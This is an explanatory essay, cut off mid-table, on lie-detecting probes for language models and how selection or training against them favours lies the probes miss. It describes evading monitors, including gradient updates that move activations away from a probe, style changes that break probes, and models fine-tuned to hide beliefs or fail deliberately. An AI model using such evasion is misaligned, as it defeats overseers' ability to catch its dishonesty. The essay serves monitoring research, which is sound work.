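# Selection pressure and gradient pressure on a truth detector

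## Truth detectors, their uses in development, and how their validity is measured

A truth detector is a classifier that estimates whether a language model's answer asserts something the model internally represents as false. Many detectors are probes, which are small statistical models, often logistic regressions, that take as input the numbers a language model computes while it reads or writes. Others classify only the text of the conversation, or score the model's replies to follow-up questions. Developers want detectors for auditing finished models and monitoring deployed ones. They can also use a detector during development to decide which answers, model versions or training updates to keep. These decisions favour whatever scores well on the detector, which includes both honest answers and lies the detector misses. How much of each the developer ends up with depends on how directly the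 detector's scores influence the model's weights, and on how good the detector was to begin with.

*Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie as a statement that the model generating it believes to be false, whether or not the model intends to mislead. EleutherAI, a research group, objects that similar definitions are too broad, because they count it as a lie when a model announces that its answer will be deceptive and then says Ankara is in Luxembourg, even though this deceives no one. Researchers also have to infer what the model believes, usually from the fact that it answers correctly when asked neutrally and incorrectly under pressure. This method works well for trivia but much less well for a model playing a role.

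### How a probe turns activations into a verdict

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer the model computes a list of numbers for every token, its activations. In the largest model of Google's Gemma 3 family, with 27 billion parameters, the list has 5,376 entries and there are 62 layers. Write h for the list at one token and one layer. A linear probe consists of a list of weights w, as long as h, and a single number b, and its score is

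score = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The product w·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results, so it is large when the activations point in the direction w. The sigmoid function σ maps this sum to a score between 0 and 1, and a high score means a probable lie.

To find w and b, a researcher collects answers labelled true or deceptive, runs them through the language model, stores the activations and fits a logistic regression, which picks the w and b that make the labels most probable. The language model's weights don't change. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) asked the model 1,000 factual questions, each with an instruction to answer honestly and again with an instruction to answer falsely. Kumar read the activations at the last token of each answer, fitted a probe at every layer and kept the layer that did best. A probe that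 scores every token of a longer text needs a rule for combining the scores. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, average them over the answer for one of their detectors. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, take the maximum, which makes sense if one sentence in a long report contains the lie.

The detector flags every answer that scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more lies but also flags more honest answers. Researchers commonly set it by fixing the share of ordinary answers they are willing to see flagged. Cooney and colleagues chose the threshold that flagged 1% of the answers to a public set of everyday instructions, then used the same threshold for the lies they wanted to catch. The share of honest answers flagged in that new setting may not be 1%.

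Truth detectors are one response to a problem that alignment researchers call eliciting latent knowledge. A capable model may represent facts that no human overseer can check, such as whether code it wrote contains a subtle vulnerability. Training on human approval rewards answers that look right to the overseer, and these may differ from what the model represents. A detector that reads the model's representations could reveal such differences, provided it works on questions for which nobody has labels.

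### Five ways to use a detector, from the loosest coupling to the tightest

In best-of-n sampling, the developer draws n answers to the same prompt and keeps the one the detector scores as most honest. The detector affects only which answer is kept, and doesn't change the model's weights or the activations each answer produces.

The developer can also choose among whole models. Training produces a series of saved copies, called checkpoints, and developers often repeat a training run with other data or another random seed. They can then keep the checkpoint or run with the lowest share of flagged answers. This is also selection pressure, meaning a choice among things that already exist. But these models have different weights, so one may have fewer flagged answers because it computes differently rather than because it lies less often.

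Truth detectors can help label training data. Language models learn partly from preference data, which consists of pairs of answers with one marked as better, and an annotator can use a detector to identify which answer is a lie. Training then adjusts the model's weights to favour the preferred answers. *Avoiding AI Deception*, by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes experiments of this kind with Llama 3 models, in which the detector's sensitivity was a key factor. A detector that missed many lies left the trained models deceptive, while a sensitive one pushed them towards honesty.

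A detector's score can be used as a reward in reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, each answer receives a reward based on its score, and the update makes higher-reward answers more probable. Under this reward pressure, the model learns only from answers it happened to produce, but the process repeats thousands of times, so a kind of lie that the detector misses once becomes more common in the next round. The effect of this pressure depends on which activations the detector reads. A live detector reads those of the model in training, which shift with every update. A frozen-copy detector runs the finished answer through an unchanged copy of the model and reads the copy's activations, so only a change in the text can change the score.

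Backpropagating through the probe is the most direct way to train against it. If s is the score, its gradient with respect to the activations h is s(1 − s)w. A developer can propagate that gradient back through the network to compute which small change to each weight would lower the score. This is called gradient pressure, and it doesn't require the model to produce an evasive answer by chance first, because the direction that lowers the score is already known to be −w. A weight change can lower the score by making the answer honest, or by moving h away from w while the answer remains a lie.

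### An honest model and a working detector are different results

Suppose a developer has 1,000 answers, 200 of them lies and 800 of them true, and discards whatever the detector flags. The detector's true positive rate, the share of lies it flags, is 95%. Its false positive rate, the share of true answers it flags, is 1%. The developer therefore discards 190 lies and 8 true answers. Of the 802 answers left, 792 are true, which raises the share of true answers from 80% to 98.8%.

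The output is now more honest by any ordinary standard. The 802 surviving answers still include ten lies, which survived because the detector missed them, so running it again at the same threshold catches none of them. Its validity, meaning how well its verdicts separate true from false answers on the outputs at hand, has gone from excellent to nil in one step, yet the developer is still better off than before. Whether the resulting model is more honest and whether the detector still works on it are separate questions, and it is often unclear which one people mean when they say a detector "survived" or "broke" under optimization.

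If a detector flags almost nothing after a training run, the model may be honest, or it may have learned to lie in a way the detector misses. A model that lies in 200 of 1,000 answers, for example, could have the same pass rate as an honest one. Only labels from another source can distinguish the two cases.

The share of flags that are correct can also mislead. It falls when the model lies less often, which is the aim, even if the detector is no worse than before. Suppose the model now lies in only ten of 1,000 answers and the detector's two rates stay the same. The detector will flag nine or ten lies and about ten honest answers, so about half of its flags will be false, whereas before 190 of 198 were correct.

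### Four measures of lost validity, and the control run

The simplest measure keeps the detector's original threshold and counts the lies that pass after training. This is the count that matters to a developer who relies on the detector as a filter, but it doesn't show whether the detector has become worse at separating lies from honest answers or the scores have only shifted. If training lowers every score by the same amount, many lies will fall below the threshold even though the detector still ranks them above the honest answers, and lowering the threshold would fix this.

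AUROC measures how well a detector ranks lies above honest answers, independently of any threshold. It is the chance that a randomly drawn lie scores as more deceptive than a randomly drawn honest answer, so 1 is perfect ranking and 0.5 is guessing. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROC because a badly placed threshold can lower accuracy even when the ranking is good. However, a detector with a good AUROC can still be useless at the threshold it uses. EleutherAI reports such a case from a lie-detection contest it entered. On one of the contest's datasets, a baseline probe supplied by the organisers reached an AUROC of 0.854 on answers from a Qwen model, but a balanced accuracy of 0.500. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so the probe did no better than guessing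 at its actual threshold.

AUROC can also fall below 0.5, which means the detector tends to rank lies as more honest than truths. Selecting on its score is then worse than selecting at random, because best-of-n sampling would tend to pick lies.

A rise in false positives is easy to overlook when only the share of lies caught is reported, because a detector can keep flagging 95% of lies by flagging nearly everything. False positives make a filter discard good answers and, in training, penalise the model for honest statements. Applying the detector to a new dataset can also raise the false positive rate, even before any optimization.

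Finally, a researcher can train a new probe on the changed model and see whether it recovers the signal. If it does, the model still represents the difference between its true and false answers, and only the old direction w no longer separates them. Retraining may also fix the detector, but its purpose here is to locate the failure. A negative result is harder to interpret, because the information may have left that layer or the new probe's training examples may be too unlike the lies in question. A positive result can also mislead, because a new probe with new labels may have learned to recognise something other than lying.

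The four numbers mean little without a control run, in which the developer repeats the procedure without the detector. For best-of-n, the developer picks one of the n answers at random. For training, the developer uses the same data and number of steps but sets the detector's term to zero. Fine-tuning for almost any purpose changes activations, and this alone may make a probe fitted beforehand less accurate. The developer can therefore attribute to the pressure only the accuracy lost beyond what was lost in the control run.

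Controls also show what a detector is measuring. Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues, in *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, tested text classifiers meant to catch sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. The classifiers caught 89% of cases when the evaluation mixed text from several models, but only 2% when it compared text from a single model. They had learned to identify which model wrote the text, and they also separated two honest models from each other. A developer who ranked training runs with such a detector would get a clear ranking that had nothing to do with honesty.

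### How accurate detectors were in 2025 and 2026

Detectors are close to perfect on the kinds of lie they were trained on. Kumar's probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.998 on every size of Gemma 3 from 1 to 27 billion parameters. Hopkins and colleagues instead fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to answer whether a transcript contained a lie, using twelve situations that lead models to lie, for example by flattering the user's opinions or pretending to be weak at chess. Fine-tuning raised AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on types of lie in the training data. On types held out of training, it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the untuned model, and neither longer training nor more varied data closed the gap. A detector trained on one kind of feigned inability did transfer to another, which suggests to Hopkins and colleagues that the classifiers pick up the surface form of a situation.

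New kinds of lie are the ones that matter for latent knowledge, so Wang and colleagues did not let any detector use labels from the situations it would face. They tested the detectors on Claude models, some as deployed and some fine-tuned to conceal a fact or a goal. Asking the model to judge its own statements gave an average AUROC of 0.82. The best method was to ask the same question of a copy fine-tuned for honesty, which gave 0.88. Probes trained on generic true and false statements did worse than simple prompting.

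AUROC overstates how well detectors perform at the low false positive rates that developers need. Zhang and colleagues had agents carry out tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment applications, then replayed the transcripts through a small open model and ran a probe on its activations. The probe's AUROC was 0.979 for reports that flatly contradicted the record. It caught 18.9% of the deceptive transcripts at a threshold that flagged 1% of neutral turns, 56.8% at 2%, and all of them at 5%. Those shares are 7, 21 and 37 of only 37 transcripts, so the exact figures deserve little weight, though the steep rise deserves some. Transcripts averaged 16 turns, so a 1% false alarm rate per turn would flag roughly 15% of honest transcripts if turns were independent.

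A detector's measured performance can depend heavily on how its threshold is set, even in well-known work. Cooney and colleagues re-implemented a widely cited 2025 design, which they call the Apollo probe. Its published true positive rate was at least 96% at a 1% false positive rate. They could reproduce this result only by copying an apparent error in the released code, which set the threshold on the scores of single tokens, although the method called for averages over whole answers. After the correction, the true positive rate fell to 73.2%. In the example of the 1,000 answers, the corrected detector would let about 54 lies through, and 93.6% of the passing answers would be true.

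Detectors that read only text have proved competitive with those that use a model's internals. In July 2026 EleutherAI entered Aletheia's Quest, a contest in which 19 teams tried to detect lies by models of 27 to 120 billion parameters. The organisers' three baseline probes averaged AUROCs between 0.57 and 0.64 over two datasets, and their baseline judge, a small language model that read the transcript, averaged 0.76. EleutherAI's text-only method, in which the judge answered the question itself, broke the suspect's reply into separate claims and checked them, reached 0.926. Adding signals from inside the suspect model raised the score only to 0.945. The team that won on the public leaderboard reached about 0.97 with internals and 0.95 without. EleutherAI later ran five of its linear probes over a wider collection of datasets, and each probe inverted on at least one, giving lies systematically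 lower scores than honest answers.

The judges succeed partly for reasons that have little to do with the reply. EleutherAI built a set of 120 conversations in which the suspect always gave the same answer, that it did not know. Repeated earlier questioning had shown that in half of them it did know. Three judge models still separated the two halves with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76, apparently because a judge that can answer a question guesses that the suspect can too. This inference is legitimate, but it only distinguishes between questions, so it can't help with best-of-n sampling, which requires choosing among several answers to the same question.

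All these figures depend on uncertain labels. When Hopkins and colleagues had a stronger model review their labels with full information, about a quarter changed. A detector that scored 0.95 against the original labels would have learned a fair number of their mistakes.

The only consistently encouraging finding is that detectors work better on larger or more capable models. Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors on 31 open models of 2 billion to about a trillion parameters, using instructions or role-play to press each model to lie about trivia it knew. All four detectors did better on more capable models (rank correlations from 0.41 to 0.71). *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, also from FAR.AI, describes stronger detectors in larger models, from 0.6 to 405 billion parameters.

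### Validity lost with no pressure on the detector

The improvement with scale holds for lies that a model is prompted to tell, but the results differ on a second test, which Cooney and colleagues built from models trained to lie. They wrote an instruction describing a hidden behaviour, had a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model respond under it, used another model to tidy the transcripts, removed the instruction and fine-tuned the Qwen model on the result. This produced 13 models. One kind assumes the user is a woman, tailors its answers accordingly and denies knowing the user's gender, and another deliberately fails mathematics questions in English.

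A model trained to say false things may come to believe them or may say them by reflex. In either case, there is no lie to detect. Cooney and colleagues therefore kept only responses in which the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief, and tested some of the models on tasks outside the training data. For example, a model translating into French has to choose masculine or feminine endings for the speaker. The gender models acted on their belief in 60% of such cases for one Qwen version and 78% for the other, and the mathematics models reasoned about failing on purpose in 94%.

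Three of the four detectors use the model's activations or output probabilities. They are the Apollo probe; the Did-You-Lie probe, which asks the model whether it lied and reads the activations at its yes or no; and a classifier that asks 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions and looks at how the probabilities of the two answers shift. The balanced accuracies below are medians.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
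|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The fourth detector, a strong language model that reads the suspect's written reasoning, kept a balanced accuracy of 0.82. It had an advantage because Cooney and colleagues had included only lies that show up in the reasoning.

The Apollo probe kept some ability to rank lies above honest answers (AUROC 0.75), but at its threshold it classified them barely better than chance (balanced accuracy 0.52). If it flagged the intended 1% of honest answers, it caught about 5% of the lies. In the example of the 1,000 answers, 190 lies would then pass, and 80.7% of the remaining answers would be true, compared with 80% without a detector.

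Cooney and colleagues trained every detector afresh on each of the 13 models, so outdated probes do not explain the drops in score. However, they trained on generic prompted lies, such as false claims about which country a city is in. The result therefore leaves open whether a probe trained on labelled examples of the hidden behaviour would have found it. Fine-tuning does not explain every drop either. When the researchers used a prompt to produce the gender behaviour in a model that had not been fine-tuned, the Apollo probe and the unrelated questions already scored near chance, so these two methods struggled with this type of lie even without fine-tuning. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version. Its decline after fine-tuning is the clearest evidence that training a lie into the weights makes it harder to detect, even when nobody trains against the probe.

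Kumar's experiment made probes fail without even fine-tuning the models. He took probes with near-perfect AUROC and had the models answer in eight styles, including pirate talk, slang, formal academic prose and sarcasm. Mean AUROC fell to 0.652 for the model with 1 billion parameters, 0.759 at 4 billion, 0.609 at 12 billion and 0.485, about chance, at 27 billion. Kumar's explanation is that larger models follow the style instruction more faithfully and so overwrite the incidental cues that the probes had learned. When he trained new probes on data that included four of the styles, they reached 0.979 at 4 billion parameters and 0.983 at 27 billion on the four styles left out of training. By this measure, the signal was still present when the original probes failed.

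A good part of the fall in AUROC from near 1 to 0.485 came from the choice of layer. In the retraining experiment, Kumar read the 27-billion-parameter model at layer 34 instead of layer 27, and the plain probe, with no styles in its training data, kept an average AUROC of about 0.92 across the same eight styles. The probes' almost perfect performance on clean data had not revealed that layer 27 was a fragile choice.

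It is also unclear what these probes detect. In 29 to 41% of Kumar's "deceptive" examples, the model ignored the instruction to lie and answered correctly. The probe scored these examples as deceptive as reliably as it did the real lies, at both model sizes he checked. It seems to detect that the model has been told to deceive, which may be useful for monitoring. In best-of-n sampling, however, all n answers share one prompt, so a probe that responds to the prompt cannot distinguish lies from honest answers. EleutherAI avoided this problem by fitting its contest probe to the difference between cases in which a model told to lie did so and cases in which it stayed honest under the same instruction. Even then, EleutherAI relied on the probe only for transcripts that involved tools and contained no claim its text judge could check.

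## Best-of-n sampling against the detector

Best-of-n sampling selects from n answers that the model writes independently, and it doesn't change the model. The detector therefore stays just as accurate on ordinary answers and can become less accurate only on the selected ones.

Scoring answers with a probe takes almost no extra computation, because the model has already computed the activations. *HSRM* (2026) describes a scorer for reasoning problems that reads the generator's activations at the end of each reasoning step and needs no further pass through the generator. *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (2025) also chooses among reasoning paths by a score computed from activations. Both methods score reasoning for correctness rather than honesty, but a developer could use a lie probe in the same way. Most of the computation then goes into generating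 the answers, and n can run into the hundreds.

### How far selection can move the answers

Suppose some kind of lie makes up a share p of the model's ordinary answers. The developer can keep such a lie only if at least one turns up among the n draws, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. This is at most np, so no kind of answer can become more than n times as common as before, however bad the detector is. A kind of lie comes close to this cap if it outscores everything else and np is small. Similarly, if ordinary answers do an average harm of k, the kept answers do an average harm of at most nk.

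KL divergence measures the shift in the whole distribution. Rank all the answers the model might give to a prompt by their score, and let u be the share of ordinary answers that score no better than a given one. For a random answer, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of n has a u below t only if all n draws do, which has probability t^n, so its density is n·u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this density over the kept answers:

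KL = log n + (n − 1) × (average of log u) = log n − (n − 1)/n,

because log u averages −1/n when u has that density.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula is an upper bound, although many papers have used it as an equality. The derivation treats u as continuous, which assumes that no single answer has a noticeable probability. If a model gives one of two answers with equal probability, the KL divergence can never exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula grows without limit as n increases. Beirami and colleagues show that the formula overstates the true value by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely answer. When answers are long and δ is one in a million, the error at n = 100 is at most 0.02 nats. The formula can be far too high for one-word answers to trivia questions, which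 researchers often use to test detectors.

The formula does not depend on the detector's quality. If no two answers tie, a perfect detector and one that ranks every lie above every truth produce the same KL divergence at the same n.

The detector's score is no better guide. Beirami and colleagues show that the kept answer outscores a fresh answer from the same model at most n/(n + 1) of the time. This limit is 91% at n = 10, 99% at n = 100 and 99.9% at n = 1,000. Going from 100 to 1,000 draws therefore raises the limit by less than one percentage point, but it brings a tenfold increase in the cap on how often each kind of lie can occur.

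### An example with one evasive lie in a thousand

Suppose a model answers a prompt truthfully 80% of the time and lies 20% of the time. The detector scores almost all the lies as more deceptive than any truth, but one answer in a thousand is an evasive lie, which it scores as more honest than every truth. Evasive lies are 0.5% of all lies, so the detector's AUROC is 0.995, close to the best that probes achieve on the kinds of lie they were trained on.

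| Answers drawn | KL divergence (nats) | Kept answer is an evasive lie | Kept answer is any lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1% | 20% |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.5% | 0.53% |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 63% | 63% |

The first few draws provide nearly all the benefit. An ordinary lie is kept only if all n answers are ordinary lies, which has a chance of about 3 in 10,000 at n = 5. Drawing more than five answers mainly gives the evasive lies more chances to appear. From n = 224 onwards, the kept answer is more likely to be a lie than a random answer is.

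The detector stops working among the kept answers long before that point. At n = 5, its AUROC on them is 0.06, because almost every remaining lie scores higher than the truths. At n = 10, the AUROC is practically zero, even though selection has cut lying from 20% to 1%. A developer who looked only at the AUROC would wrongly abandon the procedure.

Choosing a safe n requires a rough estimate of how common evasive lies are, which the detector can't provide. If a developer checks 3,000 ordinary answers by other means and finds no evasive lies, the 95% upper limit on their share is about 0.1%. At that limit, almost one in ten best-of-100 winners could still be an evasive lie. Checking the winners takes much less labelling. If 0.1% of ordinary answers are evasive lies, a sample of 30 best-of-100 winners has a 95% chance of containing at least one, because each winner is selected from 100 answers.

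### Quantilizers, and keeping the first answer that passes

The factor-of-n cap closely resembles an older proposal for limiting optimization. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduced the quantilizer, a proposal by MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor. Taylor was concerned about an agent that maximizes a stated goal and ignores whatever the goal leaves out. For example, an agent told to win money on the stock market might cause a crash.

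A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of options, such as the things people ordinarily do, and ranks them by the stated score (Carey, 2019, *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*). It then picks at random from the top share q of the distribution, in proportion to the original probabilities. With q = 0.1, it picks a random option from the best 10%. No option becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before, so if the base distribution has an average hidden harm of k, the quantilizer's average is at most k/q. Taylor also proved that no other strategy has a better guarantee when the hidden harm could be anything with that average.

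Carey shows that quantilizing gives the best guarantee only if there is a limit on how far the score can underrate an option. Detectors meet this condition because the most they can do to a true answer is flag it. However, k includes every lie the model tells. If 20% of ordinary answers are lies, the bound k/q reaches 100% at q = 0.2 and gives no guarantee. The bound becomes useful for rare, serious harms, such as a false claim about a safety test, when the developer has good reason to think their base rate is tiny.

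A quantilizer with q = 1/n has the same cap as best-of-n but selects slightly more strongly. It raises the probability of every answer in the top 1/n by the full factor of n, whereas best-of-n reaches that factor only at the top of the ranking. Its KL divergence is log n, nearly one nat more than that of best-of-n. In the example, a quantilizer with q = 1/1,000 would return an evasive lie every time, compared with 63% for best-of-1,000. A quantilizer also lets a developer set the strength of selection separately from the number of draws. A developer who draws 1,000 answers and picks one at random from the best 100 gets an evasive lie about 1% of the time.

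A threshold is a simpler way to achieve the same thing. The developer draws answers one at a time and keeps the first that passes. The kept answer is a random draw from the answers that would pass, so the procedure is a quantilizer with q equal to the pass rate. In the example, a threshold between the ordinary lies and the truths passes 80.1% of answers. Only 0.12% of these are lies, about a quarter of the lowest share that best-of-n achieves at any n. The KL divergence is log(1/0.801), or 0.22 nats.

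Drawing more answers does no harm here because the developer never compares one passing answer with another. Choosing the highest-scoring answer requires that comparison, and it favors lies that score higher than the truths. A very strict threshold has the same effect. If only the top 1% of answers pass, 10% of the passing answers are evasive lies.

The threshold preserves the detector's ordinary accuracy on each prompt, but not necessarily across prompts. Suppose a model always lies on 200 of 1,000 prompts and never on the other 800, and a developer uses the filter from the first section, which flags 95% of lies and 1% of true answers. If the developer filters once and leaves the flagged prompts unanswered, ten of the 802 released answers are lies. If the developer keeps drawing until every prompt has a passing answer, 200 of the 1,000 released answers are lies, the same share as with no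 detector, because each of those 200 prompts is redrawn until the detector misses a lie. Limiting the number of draws, and leaving the prompt unanswered once the limit is reached, avoids most of this problem. Best-of-n with a forced winner can't leave a prompt unanswered, so it returns a lie whenever all n answers are lies.

### Experiments with probe-based scores

Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, ran an early test. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It overlaps with lying when the model has represented the better answer. Papadatos and Freedman drew up to 32 answers from a small open model, OpenChat-3.5, and picked the one with the highest value of

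R − λS,

where R is the score from a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer, and S is a linear probe's sycophancy score. The probe read the reward model's activations as it processed each answer, not those of the model that wrote it. Papadatos and Freedman trained and tested it on about 400 labelled examples, and it reached 94% accuracy on the test portion.

The researchers asked for comments on 300 poems, using prompts that said the user liked the poem, said the user disliked it, or gave no opinion. GPT-4 judged whether the comment was more positive when the prompt stated an opinion than when it gave none. The gap between the "like" and "dislike" cases measures sycophancy. This gap widened as n grew when the reward model alone chose the answer, but narrowed when the probe's penalty was added. With a second reward model, Starling-RM, sycophancy fell as n grew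 even without the probe, and it fell faster with the penalty.

The pressure on the probe was mild. Papadatos and Freedman set λ so that, between answers to the same prompt, the standard deviation of the probe's term was three quarters that of the reward. If the two were uncorrelated, the probe accounted for 36% of the variance in the combined score. At n = 32, the KL divergence of the selected answers from the model's original distribution is at most 2.50 nats. If one comment in a thousand had been sycophantic and scored better than all others, such comments would have won on about nine of the 300 poems, too few to show clearly in the gap. The probe's training data also included sycophantic comments on poems. The experiment therefore supports modest selection on a kind of behaviour the probe was trained on. Papadatos and Freedman measured the behaviour of the selected answers, not the probe's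 accuracy on them.

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used a much larger n in *Features as Rewards*, a paper from Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of neural networks. They used probes to reduce hallucinations, which are false claims that the model may or may not represent as false. One pair of probes located doubtful claims in long answers by the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. The model then had to keep, withdraw or correct each claim, and further probes estimated whether the withdrawal or correction was sound. For best-of-n, the researchers sampled up to 256 responses to each claim, chose between withdrawal and correction by majority vote, and kept the highest-scoring response of the winning type.

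The share of responses that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model with web search, judged successful rose steadily up to n = 256. When Gemma graded its own responses in words from 1 to 10, selecting by those grades helped only slightly, and at n = 256 the probes were almost 15 percentage points ahead. At that n, a type of answer that made up 0.1% of responses and always got the highest probe score could have made up as much as 23% of the selected responses. The steady rise is therefore evidence that the probes had no gap of that size on Prasad and colleagues' task, or at least none that Gemini could detect.

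That qualification matters because Gemini also produced the labels for the probes' training data. If Gemini judged a false correction to be true, the probe would learn to score it highly, and the evaluation would then count it as a success. Prasad and colleagues checked labels by hand, which reduces this risk. They also had nearly 490,000 labelled corrections from the same model on the same task. Few developers would have that much data on the lies they worry about, and a detector facing unfamiliar lies is likely to have more gaps than these probes did.

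### Over-optimization at inference and ways to soften the maximum

Over-optimization occurs when selection keeps improving the score but makes the answers worse by the standard that matters. In the example, this begins at n = 6. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated it with reward models rather than probes. The researchers had a 1-billion-parameter model answer prompts written to provoke unsafe replies, selected answers with either a strong or a weak reward model, and used a language model to judge the results. With the weak reward model, quality fell at large n. Gao and colleagues had earlier compared such declines under best-of-n and reinforcement learning.

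The remedy they studied, soft best-of-n, replaces the maximum with a weighted lottery. Each of the n answers wins with a probability proportional to e^(βs), where s is its score. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows it approaches ordinary best-of-n. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the KL divergence is at most

log( n / (1 + (n − 1)e^(−β)) ).

Without the logarithm, the same expression is the maximum factor by which any answer's probability can increase. The increase is largest for an answer that scores 1 when all the others score 0. That answer is chosen with probability e^β/(e^β + n − 1), compared with 1/n under uniform sampling. At n = 1,000 and β = 2, the maximum factor is 7.3 instead of 1,000.

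Suppose that in the example the ordinary lies score 0, the truths just under 1 and the evasive lies exactly 1. With 1,000 draws and β = 2, about 3.4% of the kept answers are lies, nearly all of them ordinary ones that a sharper choice would have excluded. With β = 7, only 0.15% are lies, compared with 63% for the maximum. In the lottery, the evasive lies' tiny lead over the truths barely raises their chance of being kept, whereas the maximum always favors the higher score, however small the lead. But the cap at β = 7 is 523, so the low rate of lies depends on that lead being small. If truths scored only 0.5, about 4.5% of the kept answers would be lies.

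In the experiment by Aminian and colleagues, softening reduced the damage from the weak reward model. In their theory, the best β depends on the scorer. Their upper bound on the improvement in true quality has one term for the gain from selection and another for the scorer's errors, and both grow with β. If the scorer makes no errors, it is better to pick the highest-scoring sample. Otherwise, some intermediate β gives the best trade-off, but a developer needs independent labels to find it.

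Aminian and colleagues review other remedies. Huang and colleagues proved that best-of-n over-optimizes at large n if the scorer's error stays fixed, and they proposed a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence. This divergence grows with the square of the factor by which an answer's probability has risen, so it penalizes large increases more heavily than KL divergence does. Others combine several reward models. Combining truth detectors would help only to the extent that they miss different lies. Khalaf and colleagues developed a variant of best-of-n called Best-of-Poisson and a method for hedging against a flawed scorer.

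### Training on the kept answers

Developers sometimes train models on the answers that best-of-n selects. Beirami and colleagues note that the Llama 2 models learned from such answers, and that several groups have trained models to produce in one draw what best-of-n would have chosen. If a truth detector makes the selection, the model learns the detector's mistakes.

Repeated rounds can exceed the cap, because each new round starts from the distribution that the last one left. If training copies the distribution of kept answers perfectly, three rounds of best-of-10 give exactly the same distribution as one round of best-of-1,000, with 30 draws per prompt instead of 1,000. In the example, the three rounds raise the evasive lies from 0.1% of answers to 1.0%, then 9.5%, then 63%. A developer who added up the distances from each round would underestimate how far the model had moved. Each round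 moves the model 1.40 nats from its predecessor, 4.21 in all, but the final model is 5.91 nats from the original.

Real training doesn't copy perfectly, and the errors can help or hurt. In experiments with quantilizers, for example, Carey trained agents to imitate only the top-scoring demonstrations of three simulated tasks. In all three, they did better by the true standard than agents trained to maximize the stated score, which exploited the score's flaws. Compared with agents that imitated all the demonstrations, they were clearly better only at controlling a hopping robot. They were somewhat worse at the other two tasks, including a pinball game, the only task for which the theory offered a guarantee. Carey points out that the guarantee applies to the exact quantilizer, while a trained agent only approximates it from a limited sample.

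A language model trained on a few evasive lies may produce similar lies on prompts where it used to tell the truth, so evasive lies could become more than n times as common even within one round. It may instead learn from the far more numerous true answers to lie less overall. Comparing it with a control model trained on answers picked at random from the same n draws would show how much of either change comes from the detector.

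Unlike best-of-n alone, training on the kept answers can also make a live detector less accurate on ordinary answers. A frozen-copy detector avoids this problem, but it still can't detect the lies it missed in the training data.

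## Choosing checkpoints and training runs by the detector's verdict

A developer can use the detector to choose among finished models or checkpoints, discarding those it flags too often. A model that tells lies the detector misses can pass this selection, but the selection doesn't teach it to tell them, because no model is trained on the verdicts. Whether this makes selection safer than training against the same detector depends on where the candidates come from and what the developer does after a model fails.

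### A verdict on a whole model

A verdict on a model summarizes many answers, so chance plays little part in it. Suppose the developer runs the filter from the first section, which flags 95% of lies and 1% of true answers, on 500 answers from each of two models. A model that lies in 2% of its answers gets about 14 flags and one that lies in 20% gets about 99, so the developer can easily tell them apart.

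The detector's verdict goes wrong when a model tells lies of a kind the detector misses. If the detector catches only 5% of these lies, about the share the Apollo probe caught on models trained to lie, the model that lies in 20% of its answers gets only nine flags and looks more honest than the other model. Testing on more prompts only makes the developer more confident in the wrong ranking.

If a developer fits a new probe to each candidate, differences in flag counts may come from the probes rather than the candidates. Using one probe for all candidates avoids this, but the differences between models' activations described in the first section can still affect the flag counts.

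### Discarding failures compared with penalizing them

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (Matt MacDermott, 2025) makes the argument for selection, and a later post, *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, restates it. MacDermott writes about aligned and misaligned models, but the same numbers can describe honest and dishonest ones. Suppose a developer has a long list of training ideas, 10% of which produce an honest model. A test passes 90% of honest models and fails 90% of dishonest ones. A small change to the weights would let any dishonest model that fails the test pass it while remaining dishonest.

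The developer can pick an idea at random, train a model on it, and repeat until a model passes. In 100 training runs, nine of the ten honest models pass, and so do nine of the 90 dishonest ones. A passing model is therefore honest half the time. Since 18% of models pass, the developer needs 5.6 runs on average to get one that does.

Alternatively, the developer can change the training objective to penalize failing the test. MacDermott expects the chance of getting an honest model to stay at about 10%, because a run that would have produced a dishonest model that fails the test now produces a similar model that is just as dishonest but passes. He offers this as a plausible guess, since the result depends on how the penalty changes the course of training. The 50% figure, by contrast, follows arithmetically from the assumptions.

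Discarding failures applies the threshold rule from the previous section to models. With a pass rate of 18%, any kind of model can become at most 5.6 times as common. The dishonest models that pass reach that limit, rising from 9% of all runs to 50% of the kept models.

A second test can remove most of them, at a price in further runs:

| Tests a model must pass | Average number of runs | Kept model is honest |
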